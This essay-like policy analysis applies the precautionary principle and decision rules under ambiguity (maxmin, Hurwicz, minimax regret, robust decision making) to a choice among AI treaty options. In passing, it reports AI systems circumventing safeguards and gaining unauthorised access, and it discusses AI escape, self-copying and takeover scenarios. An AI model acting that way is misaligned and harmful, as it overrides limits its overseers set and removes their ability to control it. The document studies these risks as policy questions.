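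A simpler response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk such men do not worry about. Any such threshold is arbitrary, and the result depends on how people divide up the risks. A thousand safety measures that each removed a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster would together remove a chance of about 1%, but a regulator who considered them one at a time would reject them all.

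States face this problem when they decide separately whether to sign. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the monitoring agreement lowers it by 0.3 percentage points. If one small country accounted for a hundredth of that reduction, its signature would lower the risk by about one in 33,000, which is below Buffon's threshold, although the effect of the whole agreement is well above it. Negotiators can avoid this inconsistency by judging the treaty as a joint decision, as they would a vaccination programme in which each injection makes little difference to an epidemic.

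These puzzles matter much less when the probability is several per cent. If a halt removes 80% of a 5% risk, a catastrophe has to be only 25 times as bad as the halt for the halt to be better than doing nothing. If the risk is one in a million, the catastrophe has to be 1.25 million times as bad, so arguments about risks that small usually rely on vast numbers of future people. Errors in the estimate also matter less at 5%, where an expert may be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Confusing one in a million with one in a billion changes the value of a treaty a thousandfold.

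Even the most sceptical panel member's estimate, 0.1%, is ten times Buffon's threshold. That expert can reject both commitments without a special rule about tiny probabilities, because the monitoring agreement would cost 2 units but prevent an expected loss of only 0.3 units.

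## The precautionary principle

The expected-value argument starts from a probability of catastrophe, and the five members of the expert panel cannot agree on one. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for such cases, which share the idea that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against grave harm. Supporters often cite asbestos. Regulators waited for proof that it caused lung disease, and by the time they had it, it was too late to prevent much of the damage.

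### Legal forms

In the mid-1970s, West Germany based its environmental policy on a forerunner of the precautionary principle, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*. The best-known international version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under this principle, scientific uncertainty about a threat of serious or irreversible damage "shall not be used as a reason" to put off cost-effective protection of the environment.

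The Rio Declaration is not legally binding. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), from the same year, is a binding treaty. Article 3.3 in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention* says the parties should take precautionary measures against the causes of climate change, then repeats the Rio formula with the milder "should" in place of "shall". It adds that the measures should be cost-effective.

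Neither text covers AI. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein noted in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that variations on the principle appeared in at least 14 international documents, though lawyers disagreed about whether it had become customary law. The European Union's treaty makes it a basis of environmental policy. The United States has been less supportive. In 2002 John Graham, then the White House official in charge of regulation, said his government recognised no universal precautionary principle and compared it to a unicorn. In practice, no country is cautious about everything. Europe was stricter than the United States about hormones in beef but less strict about mad cow disease.

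### Damage, knowledge and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson compared the many formulations in 2002 and found the same three parts in all of them. A damage condition describes the harm, a knowledge condition states how much evidence must connect an activity with that harm, and a remedy follows if both conditions hold. Changing any part makes the principle weaker or stronger:

| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
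|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | A threat, without full scientific certainty | No delay to cost-effective measures because of uncertainty |
| Wingspread statement, 1998, by about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists | Any harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on those who propose the activity |
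| European Seas at Risk conference, mid-1990s | A serious worst case | A small doubt about safety | Stop the activity |

The precautionary principle's damage condition, knowledge condition and remedy can likewise be adjusted for AI. Suppose the damage is AI catastrophe and the remedy is a halt. The principle does not yet apply if the knowledge condition requires a case in which an AI system escaped and people could not recapture it, but it may already apply if a plausible account of how this might happen is enough. Far more people would accept the looser knowledge condition if the remedy were incident reporting. If the damage condition covered any harm at all, the principle would apply to most software.

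Richard Stewart, another American legal scholar, sorted the versions by what they require of regulators. The weakest is only that uncertainty should not rule out regulation. A stronger one requires a margin of safety, which keeps an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. Toxicologists similarly set limits for humans by dividing a dose that animals tolerate, usually by 100. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a wide margin of this kind, because companies had already exceeded its ceiling on training without catastrophe. Stewart's two strongest versions apply unless the developer can show that there is "no appreciable risk". One requires the best available safeguards, and the other prohibits the activity. A regulator applying either version would still have to decide whether a risk of 0.1% is appreciable.

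The term "cost-effective" in the Rio text is also ambiguous. If it means that the benefits must exceed the costs, a government needs to know the probability of catastrophe, which it doesn't. The government doesn't need that probability if the term means the cheapest way to reach a chosen level of safety. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* treats versions without the cost-effectiveness requirement as stronger than Rio's, because they can require precautions that a standard cost-benefit analysis would reject.

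### Too weak or too strong

Sunstein argues that the principle is either obvious or useless. He considers the weak versions truisms, because no sensible government demands certainty before it acts, just as people fit smoke alarms without proof that their house will burn down. The panel member who puts the risk at 0.1% can accept the Rio text and still refuse both treaties because the danger is too small to justify their burdens. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon similarly objects that if a rule merely permits precautions, a government could comply forever without taking any.

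The weak versions of the principle are less trivial than this suggests, because some people reject them. Sunstein himself cites a 1998 poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly step against global warming until people were sure it was a problem. The philosopher Daniel Steel, who wrote a 2014 book on the principle, interprets the weak version as a rule about how to decide. On his reading, if a method requires numerical probabilities that nobody has, a government should use a different method instead of waiting. This rules out doing nothing about AI merely because the risk estimates are unreliable, but it allows the position of Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust the estimates and recommend policies that do some good at any level of risk.

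Strong versions have the opposite fault. Sunstein reads them as requiring regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. He calls this "literally paralyzing" because every option, including doing nothing, creates some such risk. Without a treaty, AI might escape human control. A halt might start a war or deprive sick people of new treatments, and inspectors might leak secrets that help a reckless developer. In 2003 the philosopher Martin Peterson formulated a rule that removes any option with any chance of an outcome below some limit. The rule would remove all three of the panel's policies, since even the halt leaves a fifth of the original risk.

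Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. The death of a patient whose treatment arrived ten years late is easy to overlook because it does not appear in an incident report. But aversion to loss could also work against a treaty, because people who already rely on AI would experience a halt as a loss.

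Steel and the economist Alan Randall reply that the principle leads to paralysis only if every risk counts, however small, and acting is about as dangerous as not acting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* says that most versions apply only to severe dangers. If only catastrophes count, leaked secrets and lost profits are no longer objections to an AI treaty, but the risk of nuclear war over its enforcement still is.

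### Peterson's incoherence theorem

Peterson published a more technical objection in 2006. He argued that the principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice, so nobody can use it to choose between actions. His proof uses rough comparisons of likelihood instead of numbers and divides outcomes into "fatal" ones, which are bad enough to call for precaution, and all others. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out four premises that cannot all be true:

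- **Precaution.** If two options can lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, people should prefer the other, provided that the danger is not negligible.
- **Trade-offs.** If an ordinary outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
- **Dominance.** People should not prefer an option to one that turns out at least as well whatever happens.
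- **Ordering.** People can rank all the options, and anybody who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

The conflict is mainly between precaution and trade-offs. A government that accepts trade-offs will be indifferent between some richer, more dangerous future and some poorer, safer one. But under the precautionary premise, it must prefer the safer future whenever the difference in danger is large enough, however much poorer that future is. Peterson finds the other three premises reasonable and rejects the precautionary one.

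Boyer-Kassem accepts that the proof is valid but disputes its premises. Many advocates of precaution think that no ordinary benefit can make up for a catastrophe, so they have no reason to accept the premise about trade-offs. The proof also requires a complete list of possible outcomes, but the principle may matter most when surprises are likely, as with the chemicals that turned out to destroy the ozone layer.

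Finally, he objects that Peterson's version of precaution compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. Suppose one AI policy carries a 5% chance of an AI takeover, while another carries separate 3% chances of a takeover, an engineered pandemic and a world war. Peterson's formula could favour the second policy, even though its total risk is nearly twice as high.

Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, defended the theorem, and Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, stood by his objections. The theorem is still awkward for anyone who uses precaution to argue for a halt. People who weigh the losses from a catastrophe against those from a halt, as the expected-value argument does, accept trade-offs and have little need for a separate principle. Anyone who rejects trade-offs may have to accept a halt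 however great the losses. The panel member who put the risk at 0.1% would then have to accept any loss to reduce it to 0.02%, unless 0.1% is already negligible.

### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue the principle in 2006 by limiting where it applies. He imagines a choice between option A, which brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B, which brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows how likely the bullet is, B seems wise. Choosing B means choosing by the worst case, which would be absurdly timid as a general rule. Gardiner therefore borrows conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and allows it only when:

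- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- the decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could have unacceptable outcomes;
- the threats are realistic.

Gardiner thought climate change met these conditions because its damage was uncertain and possibly catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions.

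AI comes close to meeting the condition about probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *‘We simply do not know’*, doubts that anybody has a sound basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. But he notes that people may know a range without knowing where in it the probability lies, and a range is sometimes enough. If a government were sure that the risk was at least 1%, the monitoring agreement would be worth signing on ordinary cost-benefit grounds, because its break-even probability is 0.67%. Knowing this would not settle whether to choose a halt, which is better than monitoring only if the risk is above 5.6%.

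The condition about gains is much harder to meet for AI. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would forfeit "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. Incident reporting forfeits almost none of these gains, and mandatory testing probably forfeits few. A halt lasting decades could forfeit many, especially if Bostrom is right that superintelligence could cure ageing.

If AI would mainly make people richer, the condition might hold in rich countries. In the more risk-averse version of Jones's model, even unlimited wealth makes an average American's life only a sixth better. The condition would not hold in countries where many people still lack food or medicine, because the minimum a halt guarantees there is hard to accept. A worldwide treaty needs the support of those countries too. A short halt is easier to defend than a long one, since it postpones most of the gains instead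 of giving them up.

Some philosophers weaken this condition. Jonathan Aldred argues that an outcome may be so bad that no gain could outweigh it. McKinnon compares two mistakes a society could make about climate change, wasting money on protection it turns out not to need and allowing warming that makes survival very difficult. She thinks the second would be so much more unjust that people must avoid it, even if nobody knows how likely it is. The comparison fits AI less well, because if a needless halt to AI development delayed cures, people would die as well as lose money.

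Extinction is an unacceptable outcome. But Gardiner's rule also assumes that the cautious option guarantees a tolerable minimum, and a halt might not. States might cheat, AI might still be dangerous when the halt ended, or enforcement might lead to war. Both options therefore carry some risk of catastrophe, and a halt at best reduces it. To judge whether that reduction outweighs the drawbacks of a halt, a government has to estimate how large it is, which requires the probabilities that the rule was meant to avoid.

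### The threshold of realism

Gardiner's last condition means that governments need not guard against every imaginable disaster. But it is hard to apply without reliable probabilities, because calling a threat realistic seems to involve judging how likely it is. An alternative is to judge the explanation of how the harm would happen. The philosopher David Resnik would ask whether the explanation is coherent, whether it has precedents or good analogies, and how much it explains. A threat could pass this test even if most people thought it almost impossible.

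Expert surveys give indirect support for treating AI catastrophe as realistic. Even the median superforecaster in 2022 put its probability by 2100 at about 2%, which is higher than people usually give a risk they consider imaginary. But the surveys measured what respondents believed, and some may never have examined how a catastrophe would happen. A government should therefore treat the surveys as a good reason to examine the arguments, not as a substitute for them.

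The evidence is stronger for the early steps of a loss of control than for the later steps to catastrophe. AI systems have already circumvented safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Nobody has seen an AI system go on to resist all attempts to stop it, or kill a large part of humanity, and the case for those steps depends on theory and analogy. The threat probably passes a plausibility test like Resnik's, but it would fail one that required proof of cause and effect.

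Some philosophers think regulators should accept weaker evidence than scientists do. Scientists try above all to avoid reporting an effect that doesn't exist, while regulators may worry more about missing a real danger. Similarly, many users would rather their antivirus software block a harmless program than let in a virus. The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm object that people who keep discounting reassuring evidence will end up with distorted beliefs. A government can avoid this by keeping its risk estimate unchanged and changing only its default policy, for example by treating a new AI model as dangerous until evaluators have tested it.

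### Sunstein's version for catastrophes

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) supports precautions against worst cases for three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected value of avoiding a catastrophic loss. Politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later. Sometimes nobody can assign probabilities at all.

Only the last reason takes the principle beyond a correct expected-value calculation. The reason about politicians applies particularly well to AI, because a minister who agreed to a halt would face angry companies at once and might never be able to show that the halt had prevented anything.

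In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) nevertheless calls choosing the policy with the best worst case a terrible idea for regulation in general. He finds it attractive only in some circumstances, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. In his 2024 article, he imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with lesser dangers that are up to 90% likely. If it spent all it could to eliminate even one catastrophe, it might have nothing left for the other dangers. A government worried about AI must also find money and diplomatic effort for pandemics and nuclear weapons.

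Sunstein would ask how much worse the worst case is than the other possible outcomes, and what would be lost by avoiding it. Officials can often answer these questions roughly without probabilities. They should avoid an option if its worst case is far worse than the alternative's and it offers little in return, but choose it if its worst case is only slightly worse and its best case is far better. AI is difficult because both its worst and best cases are extreme, and Sunstein accepts that no simple rule can settle such choices.

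He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe of unknown probability is possible and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He includes AI among his examples and accepts that society may end up taking too many precautions. He also observes that earlier writers' examples of when to choose by the worst case, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look "badly out of date". An AI treaty could look just as misguided in 20 years, but wrongly rejecting one might be fatal.

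Others have followed Gardiner and Sunstein, and *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) reports growing support for precautionary principles that apply only to catastrophes. Lauren Hartzell-Nichols's eight conditions for taking precautions, for example, specify what counts as a catastrophe, how much people must know about it and which measures are appropriate.

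### Steel's consistency test

Steel keeps Manson's three parts but requires the remedy to be proportionate. According to the review of his book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, this involves two tests. To be consistent, a version of the principle must not recommend both for and against the same precaution. To be efficient, it must favour cheaper precautions. Under Steel's approach, a government would first choose a safety target, then look for the least demanding standard of evidence it could apply consistently, and take the cheapest precaution that the resulting rule recommends.

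In one of Steel's formulations, society should phase out or greatly restrict an activity if it could lead to catastrophe in a scientifically plausible way. Building ever more capable AI arguably meets this condition, but enforcing a halt might too. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, members could move from sanctions to disrupting AI work in a state that refused to join. If that state had nuclear weapons, the dispute could plausibly end in a war that killed hundreds of millions. The rule would then support both the halt and an end to its enforcement.

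Demanding stronger evidence would not solve this problem. Nuclear weapons exist and people know what they can do, so the danger of war would probably meet a stricter standard even if the danger of AI takeover did not. A supporter of the halt could reply that an unrestrained AI race might also end in war. That is possible, but the government would then have to judge which policy makes war more likely. Randall's advice that a precaution should not raise the overall level of threat requires the same comparison.

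Other treaties do better on the consistency test. A halt that all the nuclear powers accepted, with no provision for force, would be much less likely to start a war, though it would be easier to break. The monitoring agreement passes fairly easily. Inspectors might leak secrets or miss a dangerous model, but these failures add no obvious new route to a catastrophe as large as the one the agreement is meant to prevent.

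The choice of a safety target is more troublesome. Suppose the government wants the probability of catastrophe to be no higher than 1%:

| Panel member's estimate | Risk left by monitoring | Risk left by a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 1% |
| 20% | 14% | 4% |
| 60% | 42% | 12% |

Two members think the world already meets the target without a treaty. The member at 5% thinks meeting it would require a halt, and the other two think even a halt would fall short. Stating the target as a probability therefore reopens the disagreement about the risk. Negotiators could instead agree on a rule that inspectors can check, such as a ban on running models outside a secured site if they can resist shutdown.

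Randall also proposes accepting weaker evidence of a threat if the remedy is likely to reveal more about it. This favours monitoring, because incident reports and inspections would provide such information directly. A halt would leave time for research on existing models, but it would prevent anyone from observing more capable ones.

### Precaution in the AI debate

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 rely on precautionary reasoning, whether or not their supporters use the name. Aguirre's proposed licences would put the burden of proof on developers, as the Wingspread statement would. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is closer to Stewart's prohibitory version, because its restrictions would last until alignment research had succeeded for many years. Irving's case for a pause is closer to the Rio text, because he does not want to wait for researchers to settle the basic debates about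 AI.

Opponents reject different parts of the argument. LeCun denies that the threat is realistic. Trump in effect told the United Nations that the gains from AI are too large to give up, and Bostrom argues against long delays because of the deaths they might cause. Narayanan and Kapoor think those who want restrictions bear the burden of proof.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes placing the burden of proof on developers as a duty to show safety to some agreed standard, which could be strict or lenient, so they need not prove their systems completely safe. This burden also gives companies a reason to look for dangers, whereas a rule that treats products as safe until somebody proves otherwise may discourage them from looking. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri suggests sharing the burden. People who want regulation would have to produce some evidence of serious or irreversible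 harm, and developers would then have to supply information about their product before they could get approval. The mandatory testing that national leaders called for in September 2026 would put into practice much of what she proposes for developers.

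## Decision rules that need no agreed probability

Precautionary rules are usually vague about how much evidence is enough and how burdensome a precaution may be. Economists and statisticians have developed more exact rules for people who can narrow a probability to a range but not a single figure. A government advised by the five-expert panel is in roughly that position, because the experts' estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe range from 0.1% to 60%.

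In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg showed that people often treat unknown odds differently from known ones. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You win $100 if you name the colour of the ball drawn. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which implies they think red is more likely. But if yellow also wins whichever colour they name, most prefer black to red, which implies they think black is more likely. No single probability of drawing black fits both choices. People who avoid unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity, would make both.

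A government can sometimes choose without resolving the ambiguity. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" if its expected value is at least as high as the alternative's at every probability in the set. With a range of 1% to 60%, this test would favour monitoring over no commitment but would not decide between monitoring and a halt. The panel's range starts at 0.1%, so the test can't decide either comparison. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that no single way of choosing among the options that remain after such a test is best, though some are reasonable.

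### Four rules

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published the best-known rule in 1989. If C is the set of probabilities that the decision-maker takes seriously, the value of an option f is

J(f) = min { E<sub>P</sub>[u(f)] : P in C }

where u measures how good each outcome is and E<sub>P</sub> is the expected value under the probability P. The decision-maker works out an option's expected value at every probability in the set, keeps the lowest, and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anybody whose choices meet certain conditions must act as though they followed this rule. The most distinctive condition is a dislike of ambiguity, which means that hedging between two equally good options never makes things worse.

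Choosing by the worst expected value differs from choosing by the worst outcome. Catastrophe is possible under all three of the panel's policies. If it happens, the total loss is 1,000 units with no commitment, 1,002 with monitoring and 1,030 with a halt, because the treaty adds its own losses to those of the catastrophe. A government that considered only the worst outcome would therefore sign nothing.

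In a discussion paper published at the end of 1951, Leonid Hurwicz described the rules that depend only on an option's best and worst cases, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts. Under the one that bears his name, which is less pessimistic than the worst-case rule, the decision-maker chooses a number α between 0 and 1 and gives each option the value

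H(f) = α × best case + (1 − α) × worst case.

An α of 0 gives the worst-case rule, and an α of 1 gives complete optimism. Hurwicz applied the formula to outcomes, but economists also apply it to the highest and lowest expected values across a set of probabilities. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) uses this version because it requires only the set, with no judgement about which probabilities in it are more likely.

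The rule's weakness is that it ignores everything between the extremes. If two treaties do equally well at 0.1% and at 60%, the rule ranks them equally, even if one does better at every probability in between. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) notes that Hurwicz's axioms become inconsistent if the axiom about options that are never worse than others is strengthened in a natural way.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, use the whole set. An option's value in their model is

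V(f) = E<sub>μ</sub>[ φ( E<sub>π</sub>[u(f)] ) ].

The decision-maker calculates the expected value under each probability π, transforms it with a function φ, and averages the results using weights μ. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected value. If φ curves so that bad results count for more than equally large good ones, the decision-maker is averse to ambiguity. The stronger the curve, the closer the choices come to those of the worst-case rule.

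The weights μ are themselves probabilities, so a government using this model must still decide how far to trust each expert. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) studies a special case in which the decision-maker believes that data could eventually reveal the true probability. That is hard to believe of an AI catastrophe, which may happen once or never.

The fourth rule, minimax regret, comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's article *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). Regret is the difference between what an option achieves and what the best option would have achieved in the same circumstances. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, writes the rule as

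min<sub>c</sub> max<sub>s</sub> [ max<sub>d</sub> w(d, s) − w(c, s) ]

where w(c, s) is the welfare that option c produces if s is the true state of the world. For each option, the decision-maker finds the state in which it falls furthest short of the best choice, then picks the option whose greatest shortfall is smallest. In the panel's case, each possible probability of catastrophe can serve as a state.

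### The rules applied to the panel

The table uses the costs and effects already assumed for the three policies. It gives each policy's highest expected loss and greatest regret over two ranges, with the lowest figure in each column in bold:

| Policy | Highest loss, 0.1% to 60% | Greatest regret, 0.1% to 60% | Highest loss, 0.1% to 5% | Greatest regret, 0.1% to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 600 | 450 | 50 | 13 |
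| Monitoring | 422 | 272 | **37** | **1.7** |
| Halt | **150** | **29.2** | 40 | 29.2 |

Over the panel's full range, the worst-case rule and minimax regret both select the halt. If the risk is 60%, monitoring leaves an expected loss of 422 units and the halt leaves 150, so a government that chose monitoring could have a regret of 272 units. If the risk is 0.1%, the halt is the wrong choice, but its expected loss is only 29.2 units higher than that of doing nothing. The Hurwicz rule also selects the halt unless the government is extremely optimistic. It selects monitoring if the government gives the worst case a weight between about 0.01 and 0.09, and no commitment below that.

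If the range stops at 5% instead, the worst-case rule and minimax regret both select monitoring, and the Hurwicz rule never selects the halt, however much weight the worst case has. The government's attitude to ambiguity therefore matters less than whether it takes the two most worried experts seriously, and the profession is divided on that question.

The worst-case rule uses only the top of the probability range, because every policy's expected loss rises with the probability of catastrophe. It switches from monitoring to the halt when the top passes 5.6%, the same threshold as in the expected-value calculation. Minimax regret also counts the loss from a needless halt, and with a range that starts at 0.1%, it switches only when the top passes 11.4%. For a government that thought the risk was between 0.1% and 8%, the worst-case rule would therefore select the halt, while minimax regret would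 select monitoring.

The smooth model can support a halt even if the government mostly trusts the less worried experts. Suppose it gives the three lowest estimates a weight of 30% each, the expert at 20% a weight of 8%, and the expert at 60% only 2%. Monitoring then has the lowest average loss, at 34.4 units compared with 39.3 for the halt. The government can express aversion to ambiguity by squaring each expected loss before averaging, which makes large losses count for much more. The averages become about 5,600 for monitoring and 1,900 for the halt, so the halt becomes the preferred option.

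These results leave out the risk that a halt might itself cause a disaster as bad as AI catastrophe, and the probability of that is also disputed. Over the panel's full range, the worst-case rule would switch back to monitoring if the highest estimate of this added risk exceeded 27%, and minimax regret would do so at 24%. Without the expert whose estimate is 60%, those thresholds fall to about 7% and 4%. Using a wide range of probabilities for AI catastrophe while treating the treaty's effects as certain biases the comparison towards the treaty.

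Compromise can also reduce regret. Manski shows that a planner who can give different treatments to different patients minimizes maximum regret by dividing the patients between the treatments, much as a careful investor divides savings between companies. Governments could compromise on AI by forbidding the largest training runs and only monitoring smaller ones. Halting AI in half the world would not protect that half, because one unrestricted laboratory elsewhere could endanger everybody.

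### Voting on policies

A government could also ask the experts to choose a policy instead of combining their probabilities. If each member judges by expected loss, the five rank the policies like this:

| Panel member's estimate | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No commitment | Monitoring | Halt |
| 1% | Monitoring | No commitment | Halt |
| 5% | Monitoring | Halt | No commitment |
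| 20% | Halt | Monitoring | No commitment |
| 60% | Halt | Monitoring | No commitment |

Monitoring and the halt tie on first choices, with two votes each. In pairwise votes, monitoring beats no commitment 4–1 and the halt 3–2. The halt would beat no commitment 3–2, so the panel would recommend a halt if nobody had drafted a monitoring agreement.

Monitoring wins because it is the median expert's first choice and the policies can be ordered so that every expert prefers options closer to their own favourite. If the expert at 60% moved to 99%, or the one at 0.1% moved to one in a million, no vote would change. An expert therefore gains nothing by exaggerating a probability, which is an advantage over averaging.

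But a vote gives each member equal weight, however much they think is at stake. By their own estimates, the three members who prefer monitoring to the halt would save 27.5, 23 and 3 units if their choice were adopted, while the two who prefer the halt would save 72 and 272. A government that gives each expert's view some chance of being right has reason to care about that difference. The result also depends on who is on the panel. Adding two experts who put the probability at 20% would turn the 3–2 vote for monitoring into a 4–3 vote for the halt, so the dispute over the range of probabilities could become a dispute over appointments.

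### Robust decision making

All of these methods start with a fixed list of policies. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND, an American research organisation, is also a way to improve the list. Lempert's *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019) describes it as using computers to make better decisions under deep uncertainty, without trying to make better predictions.

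In exploratory modelling, analysts test a proposed policy by running a computer model of the problem hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) explains that the aim is to learn how conclusions change across many plausible models, so the accuracy of any single run matters little. If the full model is slow, analysts can train a faster statistical imitation of it. *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025) does this to test Indian electricity policies in thousands of scenarios.

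The analysts then look for what the failures have in common. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) defines failures as combinations of assumptions under which a policy misses its performance requirements. A good description includes most of the failures (high coverage) and few successes (high density), and it should be simple enough for officials to understand. Once the analysts know when the policy fails, they redesign it and test it again.

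Lempert and David Groves used the method on the long-term plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to an area east of Los Angeles, and published the results in 2010. They found that the plan could become very expensive if rainfall declined sharply, climate change reduced imported supplies more than expected, and less rain soaked into the groundwater. The plan did better when the agency could adapt it as conditions changed. It did better still after a redesign that expanded groundwater storage and recycling sooner, and added measures to save water and capture storm water if managers foresaw shortages. The managers did not have to agree on how likely a dry future was.

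A small version of the method can be tried on the three AI policies. Take the panel's five probabilities, and suppose that a halt costs either 30 or 100 units and removes either 80% or 50% of the risk, while monitoring removes either 30% or 10%. This gives 40 possible futures. The table counts those in which each policy does worse than the best of the three by more than a given margin:

| Policy | More than 20 units worse | More than 50 units worse | More than 100 units worse |
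|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Monitoring | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| Halt | 21 | 13 | 0 |

Monitoring fails least often if failure means a shortfall of 20 or 50 units, but the halt is the only policy that never falls short by more than 100. Either policy can therefore be called "robust", depending on how large a shortfall the government is willing to risk. The counts also give all 40 futures equal weight, although few people would think them equally likely.

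The pattern of failures is more useful than the totals. At the 20-unit margin, monitoring fails only when the risk is 20% or more. That condition covers all 12 failures, and 12 of the 16 futures that meet it are failures, a density of 75%. Narrowing it to a risk of 60% raises the density to 100% but lowers the coverage to two-thirds. Sixteen of the halt's 21 failures occur when the risk is 1% or less, and the other five occur when the halt costs 100 units. A negotiator could use this pattern to redesign monitoring so that it triggers stronger action when the risk looks high, or to look for a less costly halt.

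Nobody seems to have done large-scale exploratory modelling for an AI treaty. The forum post *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes generating tens of thousands of scenarios for AI policy organisations, and its writer had not seen any computational work of this kind in the field. The post also warns that many organisations relying on the same model might all make the same mistakes. A larger difficulty is the lack of a good model. Water engineers disagree about future rainfall but know how a reservoir fills, whereas AI experts disagree even about whether a highly capable system would try to escape human control.

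RAND has applied the idea to AI without the computation. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, ask how governments should prepare when forecasts of human-level AI differ by decades. They recommend investments that would be useful whether it arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through an unexpected technical route. These include technical expertise, forums for international coordination and the ability to evaluate AI systems. They think strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if human-level AI will arrive soon.

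This supports something like the monitoring agreement, but the classification rests on judgement, and the report is written mainly for American officials. It includes maintaining the United States' competitive advantage among its aims for government. A policy that is robust by that standard may look much worse to the Chinese government, so negotiators would first have to agree on what counts as success. Sarma and colleagues also admit that the usual argument for preparing early could justify almost any precaution, because it assumes that too little preparation is worse than too much. The harms of bad regulation they list include research that nobody pursues, which is hard to measure.

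Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, suggests a practical use for the same thinking. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for specified emergencies, such as a model that had copied itself outside a company's control but could not improve itself. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. People who disagree about how likely an emergency is may still be able to tell one another how they would respond. The proposal is untested, and it addresses what to do if prevention fails but not how much prevention is justified.

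### Pessimism and the choice of range

Critics of worst-case reasoning most often complain that it is too pessimistic. If 99 experts put the risk at 0.1% and one put it at 60%, the mean would be only 0.7%, but the worst-case rule and minimax regret would still select the halt because the range of estimates would be the same. Few people would want a single dissenter to have that much influence over the decision, even one with good arguments.

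Supporters can answer that the set need not include every probability that somebody has proposed. Caution also need not favour new restrictions. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows how well off people are now but knows only how many of them would prefer a new policy. The worst-case rule keeps the existing policy whatever the vote, while minimax regret can favour the change if enough people want it. Under the worst-case rule, a planner who was sure that AI was harmless but unsure of a treaty's effects would likewise reject the treaty.

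The rules also respond differently to evidence. According to *Learning Against Nature* (2026), decision-makers in worst-case models often learn nothing from new information, a problem that minimax regret avoids. Failure to learn would be a serious fault in a treaty whose main benefit was information from inspectors.

Removing extreme estimates makes the rules less pessimistic, but somebody has to decide which ones to remove. Manski replies that the set of estimates is subjective but should not be arbitrary, and that researchers should derive it from data and credible assumptions. In his example, three doctors' records put patients' chances of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If it is credible that all three groups of patients have the same chance, that chance must be between 50% and 60%, where the ranges overlap.

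Climate researchers can do something similar because they have many models built on the same basic physics. In 2021, Manski and two colleagues used minimax regret to choose a climate policy without first deciding which model was right. Nothing comparable limits the range for AI catastrophe. The sceptics and the concerned specialists in the 2023 debate might give ranges that did not overlap, which would show only that at least one group's assumptions were wrong.

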